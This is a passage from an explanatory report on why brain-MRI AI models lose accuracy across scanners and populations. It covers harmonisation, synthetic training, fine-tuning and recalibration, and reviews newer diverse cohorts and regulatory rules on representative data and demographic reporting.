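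−0.52 = 26 × (change per year) + (scanner difference)

The equation fits both a loss of 0.02 ml a year with no scanner difference and a loss of 0.01 ml a year with an ADNI scanner that reads 0.26 ml too low. Scanning more people aged 49 and 75 would not show which explanation is right.

Some of IXI's participants are as old as ADNI's, so ComBat can compare the cohorts at the ages they share. Without that overlap, its correction would depend on the brain shrinking at the same rate from IXI's ages to ADNI's. If shrinkage speeds up in old age, ComBat would then treat the extra loss as a scanner difference and remove it. A variant called ComBat-GAM, which *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) describes, allows the rate to change with age, but it still needs overlapping ages to separate that change from the scanner difference.

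Limiting datasets to the ages they share can discard much of the data. *Predicting Body Mass Index From Structural MRI Brain Images* kept 269 IXI participants in an age range that matched UK Biobank's. It excluded all scans from the Institute of Psychiatry's scanner because only 23 people scanned there were in that range.

ComBat can also fail when the cohorts overlap in age but differ in other ways. If people in one cohort have had more schooling and ComBat's model leaves schooling out, ComBat may remove any related brain difference along with the scanner effect. If every patient came from ADNI and every healthy person from IXI, ComBat could not separate the effect of the disease from that of the site, even with diagnosis in its model.

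Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a site. *Fed-ComBat* pools seven studies and treats each study as one site. A single correction for all of ADNI can't remove differences between its dozens of scanners.

ComBat can still help when its assumptions roughly hold. *Mitigating MRI Domain Shift in Sex Classification* (2025) reports that ComBat significantly improved the accuracy of models tested on a dataset they were not trained on. But a new hospital must first collect enough scans to estimate its own shift and scale. In the earlier experiments, ComBat also did not significantly improve foundation-model features at new sites.

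### Harmonising whole images

Other methods alter the images so that scans from different sites look alike. Developers often check the result with a classifier trained to recognise each site from the original scans. If it can't identify the sites from the altered scans, they conclude that the site differences have gone.

*Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (Islam, García Cuenco and colleagues, 2026) shows that a site classifier's accuracy can fall after harmonisation even when much of the site information remains in the scans. The study tested seven harmonisation methods on 1,112 ABIDE scans from 17 sites. One method, HACA3, lowered the balanced accuracy of a classifier trained on the original scans from 0.95 to 0.25, but a new classifier trained on the harmonised scans scored 0.75.

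Simply blurring the scans reduced the original classifier's accuracy to 0.07, about chance level, while moving their brightness further from the target site's. The result also depended on random variation in training, as five classifiers trained by the same recipe scored from 0.13 to 0.59 on the same altered scans.

If a classifier can still identify the site after harmonisation, that doesn't prove harmonisation has failed. A classifier could identify the site from the outline of the head alone with an accuracy of 0.73 to 0.86, and a method that removed differences in shape could also remove real anatomy. The study used one slice per person and, except for HACA3, its own untuned versions of the methods, so it is more useful for deciding how to test harmonisation than for choosing a method.

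### Training on artificial images

A developer can instead train a model to ignore the scanner. *SynthSeg* (2021) introduced a network that outlines brain regions and was trained without any real scans. Each training example starts as a map that labels every voxel by region. Software bends the map slightly, gives each region a random brightness, adds flaws such as uneven brightness across the image, and lowers the resolution by a random amount. The network learns to recover the labels from the resulting image.

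Grey matter may be darker than white matter in one artificial image and brighter in the next, so the network can't identify regions by brightness alone and has to rely on shape and position. The images needn't look realistic, because the aim is to cover more variation than real scanners produce.

*SIAM* (Valabregue, Khemir and colleagues, 2026) extended the method by also varying the thickness of the cortex and the size of deeper structures. It needed labelled maps of only six people. The table gives Dice scores for outlining the brain's grey matter and includes FastSurfer, a network trained on real T1-weighted scans, for comparison.

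| Test scans | FastSurfer | SynthSeg | SIAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Connectome Project, 3T | 0.967 | 0.848 | 0.938 |
| Mindboggle, several scanners | 0.951 | 0.832 | 0.910 |
| Ultracortex, 9.4T | 0.731 | 0.804 | 0.916 |
| Newborns | 0.263 | 0.824 | 0.912 |

FastSurfer has an unfair advantage in the first two rows because it was trained to copy outlines from the program that made the reference outlines. The networks trained on artificial images did much better on the unusual scans. SIAM's outlines of one person's T1-weighted and T2-weighted scans agreed almost as well (0.952) as its outlines of two T1-weighted scans (0.954).

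But a model whose results don't depend on the scanner may also miss small changes in the brain. Valabregue and colleagues tested this on simulated scans based on 20 healthy ADNI participants, with the cortex thinned by up to a millimetre. SynthSeg's estimates of the grey matter lost were off by 68% on average, compared with 24% for SIAM and 25% for FastSurfer. This matters because dementia researchers often want to measure this kind of shrinkage.

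SynthSeg also works less well on very poor scans. On scans from 64-millitesla scanners, whose field is about a fiftieth as strong as 3T, its outlines had an average Dice score of only 0.57 against its outlines of 3T scans of the same people. *UniField++* (2026) raised this to 0.80 by first converting the weak-field scans into artificial 3T images. The score doesn't show whether the conversion preserved small signs of disease.

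Puglisi, Rondinella and colleagues (2024) trained *SynthBA* to estimate brain age using five datasets, including ADNI and IXI, and tested it on OASIS-3. They randomised contrast and resolution during training but did not stretch or bend the brains, because that could imitate ageing. On standard T1-weighted scans, SynthBA's error was 4.5 years, slightly worse than the 4.1 years of a network trained on real T1-weighted scans. On T2-weighted scans, SynthBA's error was 5.2 years and the other network's was 11.3. On FLAIR scans, the errors were 5.0 and 5.9 years, respectively.

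Random contrast helped most when the new scans looked very different from the training scans. It can't make up for people missing from the training data, because the brain shapes still come from the original participants.

Other software generates complete scans of imaginary people at chosen ages. *FlowLet* (2026) added such scans to a brain-age model's training data and cut the error among people aged 44 and over in Dallas from 6.38 to about 5.3 years. Scans from another generator raised the error to 7.36 years.

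### Fine-tuning on local scans

Wood, Townend and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising brain age estimation through transfer learning*, trained brain-age models on up to 18,890 routine scans from two London hospital trusts, where about 40% of patients were not White. They then tested the models on public datasets, both unchanged and after fine-tuning on 80% of the new scans, and compared them with new models trained only on those scans. The table gives the errors in years.

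| New scans | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IXI, T2-weighted | 4.21 | 3.08 | 4.83 |
| IXI, T1-weighted | 7.86 | 4.12 | 5.66 |
| OASIS-3, FLAIR | 9.87 | 3.88 | 4.80 |
| ADNI 3, FLAIR | 8.49 | 3.78 | 4.34 |

The T2-weighted IXI scans were the same kind as the training scans, so there was less to repair. The others differed in slice direction or resolution. In a separate experiment, accuracy improved quickly with 25 to 100 local scans and levelled off after about 200. One of the two trusts runs Guy's Hospital, which also supplied IXI scans, so IXI is not entirely new to these models.

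Age is an easy label to obtain, so 25 scans may not be enough for a diagnostic model. The results also come mostly from healthy volunteers. *Mind the Gap* found that features from a pretrained brain-age model predicted Alzheimer's disease less well than a network trained directly to predict it. A hospital may therefore need to start from a model built for a similar purpose.

Fine-tuning on very few images can make a model worse. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) adapted an ultrasound model to a cheap handheld probe. The model's average error was 17.06 mm before fine-tuning, and training on two images significantly increased it. Larger sets gave better and more consistent results, but the best set achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. The local labels set that limit, because the experts' tracings differed from the hospital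 record by 10.44 mm. Training on more images with the same labelling errors would not remove those errors.

Wood and colleagues do not report whether fine-tuning made their models less accurate at the original hospitals. Puglisi and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning can make a model less accurate on other kinds of scan. They fine-tuned Wood and colleagues' T1-weighted model on their own T1-weighted scans and tested it on OASIS-3. Its error fell from 11.5 to 4.3 years on T1-weighted scans and from 28.4 to 7.5 years on FLAIR scans, but rose from 13.3 to 30.8 years on T2-weighted scans.

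The original hospital can avoid such losses by keeping the old version of the model. A single model for every hospital would need the kind of protection that Mamalakis and colleagues used for Alcmaeon.

### Recalibrating the output

Recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its estimates. *Brain age gap, dementia risk factors and cognition in middle age* first uses a simple form of ComBat to remove site differences from the estimated ages. It then fits a straight line, a × age + b, to those estimates and applies this correction:

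corrected estimate = estimate + age − (a × age + b)

Measuring a constant error needs far less data than retraining a network. If individual errors have a standard deviation of five years, about 100 local people are enough to measure the constant error to within one year.

The correction uses the person's real age, however, so the corrected estimates can't be used to judge the model's accuracy. For example, if a model estimates 60 for everyone, the fitted line is flat at 60, and the corrected estimate is 60 + age − 60, which is exactly the person's age. The error is zero even though the model has learned nothing from the scans.

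Subtracting a constant error also cannot restore lost information. If every IXI age estimate from the SFCN network trained on UK Biobank shifted by the same amount, the correlation with real age would still be only 0.55. Changing a diagnostic model's cut-off cannot restore lost information either.

### Matching the remedy to the shift

| What differs | Most suitable remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
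| The people (population shift) | Add the missing groups to the training data, or fine-tune on them | Labelled scans of those groups |
| How common the disease is (prevalence shift) | Recalibrate the probabilities and move the cut-off | The share of local patients with the disease |
| How the disease looks (manifestation shift) | Fine-tune | Local scans with reliable diagnoses |
| How doctors assign labels (annotation shift) | Relabel some scans under one set of rules, then fine-tune | Experts' time |
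| The scanner or settings (acquisition shift) | Train on varied artificial images, or use ComBat on measurements | For ComBat, 16 to 32 healthy people per site, with overlapping ages |
| Who takes part (sample selection) | Selection weights | Data on the people who did not take part |

Local labelled scans are useful for most of these remedies, but a hospital also needs some for testing. If it has 100 and uses them all for fine-tuning, it can't tell whether the model has improved. Cheng and colleagues divided their participants into ten groups and fine-tuned the model ten times, each time leaving out a different group for testing. This let them test the method on every participant, using a version of the model that hadn't been trained on that person.

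## Are newer cohorts and regulations widening who is represented?

Newer cohorts are widening the range of people in brain-imaging data, though none described here is close in size to UK Biobank, which has scanned 100,000 participants. Most are large enough to test or fine-tune a model but too small to pretrain one. Regulation has changed less. Device makers rarely publish results by ethnic group, and the European Union's rule on representative data will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

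### HABS-HD

The Health and Aging Brain Study—Health Disparities (HABS-HD) recruits Mexican American, Black and non-Hispanic White adults aged 50 and over around Dallas and Fort Worth in Texas. Its goal is 1,000 people in each group, according to *Characterizing Plasma Biomarkers of Alzheimer's in a Diverse Community-Based Cohort* (2022). That analysis included 852 Mexican American and 775 White participants but only 235 Black participants, because the study had recently begun recruiting Black people. *Cross‐Sectional Comparison of Structural MRI Markers of Impairment in a Diverse Cohort* (2025) later used data from 2,870 participants across the three groups. *Bilingualism and cognitive aging in ethnically diverse older adults* (2026) reports that participants return about every two years and can take the tests in English or Spanish.

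HABS-HD scans everyone at one centre on the same PET and 3T MRI machines. If a model is less accurate for one ethnic group there, the scanner is an unlikely cause. ADNI doesn't allow this comparison because it uses dozens of scanners and has few Black participants.

HABS-HD has a single centre, so it can't test how a model performs on a different scanner, and its Mexican American participants from north Texas may differ from other Latino groups. It excludes people with type 1 diabetes, recent cancer or severe mental illness. It recruits from the community instead of from memory clinics, so people with dementia are probably a small minority. A developer who held back a fifth of 1,000 Black participants for testing would have 200 people, most of them without dementia. That leaves too few people with dementia to reliably detect even a ten-point gap in sensitivity.

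Any qualified scientist can apply for HABS-HD data by submitting a study proposal, according to UNT Health, the university that runs the study. UNT Health releases new data every six months and keeps the raw scans at LONI, the archive that also holds ADNI's. HABS-HD is open and large enough for fine-tuning, but its healthy participants can't serve as an external test of the foundation model Alcmaeon because Alcmaeon was pretrained on their data.

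### BrainLat

*The BrainLat project, a multimodal neuroimaging dataset of neurodegeneration from underrepresented backgrounds* (Prado, Medel and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset from Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. The 780 participants include 278 people with Alzheimer's disease, 163 with a form of frontotemporal dementia, 57 with Parkinson's disease, 32 with multiple sclerosis and 250 healthy people. Some had no MRI scan, only a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

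Anyone can find the data on Synapse, an online research repository. The scans come from GE, Siemens and Philips machines at 1.5T and 3T, and Prado and colleagues did not correct for differences between them so that users could choose their own method. One of the 3T machines is a Siemens Skyra, the scanner UK Biobank uses for brain scans. Testing a UK Biobank-trained model on the Skyra scans alone would change the people but not the type of scanner, although the settings could still differ.

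BrainLat is riskier as a training set because the mix of patients and healthy people varies greatly between cities. The table combines the centres in each city.

| City | Alzheimer's patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Santiago | 118 | 115 |
| Lima | 73 | 7 |
| Buenos Aires | 43 | 80 |
| Bogotá | 23 | 46 |
| Mexico City | 21 | 2 |

A model that learned only to recognise the city, and labelled everyone from Lima and Mexico City as a patient and everyone from Buenos Aires and Bogotá as healthy, would be right for 220 of the 295 people in those cities (75%) without detecting any disease. The figure would change if we counted only people with MRI scans. Testing the model on each city in turn, after training it on the others, would help to expose such a shortcut.

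The Alzheimer's patients also averaged 11.9 years of education, compared with 14.7 for the healthy people, and were about four years older. The patients from one Colombian site have a rare inherited form of the disease that starts early. BrainLat had no data on income or genetics when it was released, though Prado and colleagues expected to add both by 2026.

Researchers have mainly used BrainLat to study disease and to test existing measures. For example, *DunedinPACNI estimates the longitudinal Pace of Aging from a single brain image* (2025) applied a measure of ageing speed to 368 BrainLat participants. Many more scans may follow from ReDLat, the consortium whose clinics supplied BrainLat. *Emerging directions in tauopathy research* (2026) reports that ReDLat has more than 4,000 participants in six Latin American countries and the United States. *The landscape of dementia research, diagnosis,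 treatment, and care in Latin America* (2026) reports that ReDLat has screened over 5,000 people in 12 countries. Both figures count people rather than brain scans.

### Collections in Asia and Africa

Asia has several cohorts modelled on Western ones. *Advancing global dementia research through equity and inclusion* (Vilor-Tejedor, Danso and colleagues, 2026) lists J-ADNI in Japan, the Indian dementia study LASI-DAD, and a worldwide ADNI network that includes China, Korea and Taiwan. The paper also scores countries on their participation in major dementia cohorts, their sample sizes, and how visible and reusable their data are. African and South Asian countries scored very low. The scores partly reflect how often other researchers reuse the data, so a low score does not always mean that a country has few scans.

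A few hundred scans can still be useful for training. Adding J-ADNI's 413 scans to a brain-age model's training data more than halved its error on Japanese participants. The African collections in the foundation-model tests each had fewer than 150 cases, so they can reveal large failures but are too small to measure minor ones.

India is also building its own image collections. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (Rana, Bhagat and colleagues, 2026) describes Medical Imaging Datasets for India (MIDAS), which grades each dataset from Bronze to Diamond on how representative, well documented, technically sound and well governed it is. The first dataset, released in October 2024, has 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six cancer centres. A dataset of lesions in the dura, the membrane around the brain, followed in March 2025. Both record age, gender and ethnicity. But the mouth images have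 a non-commercial licence, so a company could not freely use them to build a product, and they would not help train a dementia model.

Rana and colleagues also cite a review of 110 public MRI datasets that found none from low- or middle-income countries. There are now at least two, BrainLat and the African tumour collection, although both are small.

### Our Future Health

Our Future Health aims to recruit five million adults in the UK, ten times as many as UK Biobank. *Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants* (Straub, Benonisdottir and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 2.5 million have enrolled and that researchers have questionnaire data on 1.9 million. The data also include body measurements, genetic data and linked hospital, cancer and death records, but no scans. The clinic visit is a 15-minute appointment for a blood sample and measurements such as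 height, weight and blood pressure, according to *Cohort Profile* (Cook, Adams and colleagues, 2025).

Like UK Biobank, the new cohort has a low response rate, estimated at 4.5% compared with UK Biobank's 5.5%. The table uses Cook and colleagues' figures to compare the people who had completed the questionnaire by June 2025 with the census.

| Group | People | Share of cohort | Share of UK adults |
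|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,673,311 | 90.0% | 85.1% |
| Asian | 100,195 | 5.4% | 7.9% |
| Black | 28,189 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 164,404 | 8.8% | 18.7% |
| Most deprived fifth of areas | 221,139 | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| Least deprived fifth of areas | 518,544 | 27.9% | 20.0% |

People from poorer areas also drop out more often after consenting. People from the most deprived fifth of areas made up 13.1% of those who consented, but only 10.9% of those who completed the questionnaire and gave a usable blood sample. Using later data, Straub and colleagues found that the most deprived groups and all but one ethnic minority group were under-represented.

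The cohort only partly fits the usual picture of healthy volunteers. Among men, 7.4% smoked, compared with 13.2% in a national health survey, and lung cancer was less common than in national records. But participants reported more depression and anxiety than national estimates, and fewer of them gave their health the top rating. Question wording may partly explain the difference in health ratings, because the top answer was "excellent" in one questionnaire and "very good" in the other.

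For imaging, the cohort is mainly useful as a list of people to invite. Participants have agreed to let researchers contact them again, and a study can choose whom to invite by ethnicity, deprivation or disease. UK Biobank has scanned about a fifth of its members. Scanning the same share of the Black participants in the table would give an imaging study about 5,600 people, several times the HABS-HD target. Those who accepted would still have volunteered twice, first for the cohort and then for the scan, as in UK Biobank.

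Researchers anywhere can apply to use the data for health research in the public interest. They pay an access fee and work on a secure online platform.

### What device makers disclose

A company can train a model on a narrow cohort and test it on a wider one, but doctors can judge the result only if the company says who was in the test. Rana and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that only 3.6% of US regulatory files on AI devices disclose race or ethnicity and fewer than 1% give socioeconomic data. In the same review, 46.1% of the files gave detailed performance results of any kind.

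Rana and colleagues' abstract describes the 3.6% as files that report "geographic or racial diversity", but disclosing race is different from reporting diversity, since a file can disclose that everyone in a test was White. A company may also have tested its device on several ethnic groups without publishing the results, so the figure measures disclosure, not how many devices work equally well across groups.

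A release from Osaka Metropolitan University shows that news reports in September 2026 about poor demographic reporting came from a separate study of published research. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) examined 545 studies that tested 252 radiology products on patients. The studies cover all parts of the body, and the literature search ended in November 2024.

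Most of the studies (392) divided their patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 gave both the number of patients and the product's performance for each group. Ethnicity was reported least often, with 45 studies giving a breakdown and eight giving both numbers and results. Studies of brain products reported results by any demographic group less often than average, in ten of 117 cases. Studies of MRI products of all kinds did so in seven of 90.

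Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group. Reporting also did not differ clearly between manufacturer-funded studies and others, so independent researchers leave out these results too.

Walston and colleagues show how much an overall score can conceal. The lowest possible sensitivity for a group is:

1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ group's share of the patients with the disease

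A group's sensitivity is lowest if every missed case falls in that group. If overall sensitivity is 84% and women make up 47% of the patients, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. The lowest possible sensitivity drops quickly for smaller groups. Of the 399 people who had Alzheimer's dementia when they joined ADNI, 17 were Black, so a model could miss all 17 and still have an overall sensitivity of almost 96%. Such an extreme result is unlikely, but the overall score alone can't rule it out.

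Results by group are informative only if the groups are large enough. For a tuberculosis test with 90% sensitivity, Walston and colleagues estimate that a study needs at least 139 infected people of each sex to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. If a tenth of patients have tuberculosis, that means about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. By the same reasoning, a study that recruited patients as they arrived would need about 35,000 patients to measure sensitivity equally well in a group that made up 4% of the total. Deliberately recruiting more people from that group would be far cheaper.

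### What the rules ask for

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, which include most AI for medical imaging. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used, and the data must reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of use as far as the purpose requires. Developers must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could harm people's health.

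The article sets no minimum number or percentage for any group and does not require a new dataset for every country. A company selling an ADNI-trained classifier to Portuguese memory clinics would have to consider whether ADNI's North American research volunteers and its scanners were similar enough to the clinics' own patients and scanners.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed that date to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date applies to AI in all products that EU safety law already regulates, while the start date for other high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027.

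The United States relies more on recommendations. In draft guidance from January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised developers to use data that represent the intended patients and to report performance for relevant groups. FDA guidance does not bind companies. Walston and colleagues point out that FDA clearance, like the European CE mark, shows that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but not that it is safe and unbiased for each group of patients. Neither system requires companies to publish their evidence in a peer-reviewed journal.

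Voluntary standards call for more detail. STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 recommendations in December 2024. It recommends that dataset creators explain why and how they collected the data, which groups are included or left out, how they recorded traits such as ethnicity, what data are missing and what biases they know of. IXI's brief public description would fall well short of this. The project also recommends that developers decide in advance which groups may be at risk and report performance for each.

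Demographic reporting alone would not cover the scanner problems that explain much of the lost accuracy in brain imaging. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* describes recommendations that datasets also list the make and model of each scanner. A hospital could then check whether a product's test data included machines like its own, but documentation doesn't make a sample more varied.

### What stands in the way

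Cost is an obstacle. UK Biobank's imaging study cost more than £60 million for 100,000 people, or more than £600 each. At £600 each, scanning 5,600 Black participants from Our Future Health would cost about £3.4 million, and a smaller study would probably cost more per person. Checking labels, correcting errors and maintaining the files also cost money after the scans are done. Rana and colleagues suggest combining development loans, charitable grants and a small levy on AI-assisted tests, but note that nobody has published figures on the financial return from such work.

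MRI scanners are also scarce in much of Africa and South Asia, and they need a steady power supply and trained staff. Cheaper low-field machines could reach more people, but their lower-quality images would add an acquisition shift.

Researchers in poorer countries can have trouble using even existing data. *Creating diverse and inclusive scientific practices for research datasets and dissemination* (Kam, Badhwar and colleagues, 2024) lists unreliable networks, access fees, a lack of storage and computing power, and rules that require a partner institution. The first release of ABCD, an American study of adolescent brains, was about 13.5 terabytes for some 10,000 people. A university that can't store or process that much data can't easily pretrain a model on it and then adapt it to local patients.

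Privacy law affects both scans and information about the people scanned. Rana and colleagues note that many poorer countries now have data protection laws, including India's 2023 law, but that few make clear whether clinical research data may cross borders. Ethnicity is sensitive information in many countries, so a hospital may be reluctant to record or share it, even though it is needed to test for fairness. The AI Act allows developers to process such data, under safeguards, where they need it to detect and correct bias.

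Some countries also want to decide how others use their scans. Rana and colleagues call this data sovereignty, by which they mean that the institutions closest to the patients control access, check models and share in the benefits. They distinguish it from keeping the data inside the country. They propose a shared system among poorer countries in which hospitals keep their data and accredited laboratories test models on that data.

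A foreign developer could then learn how well a model works on Indian or Nigerian patients without receiving any scans. To improve the model, the developer would also need permission to train it on those scans, perhaps through federated learning. With federated learning, each hospital would need enough computing power to train the model.
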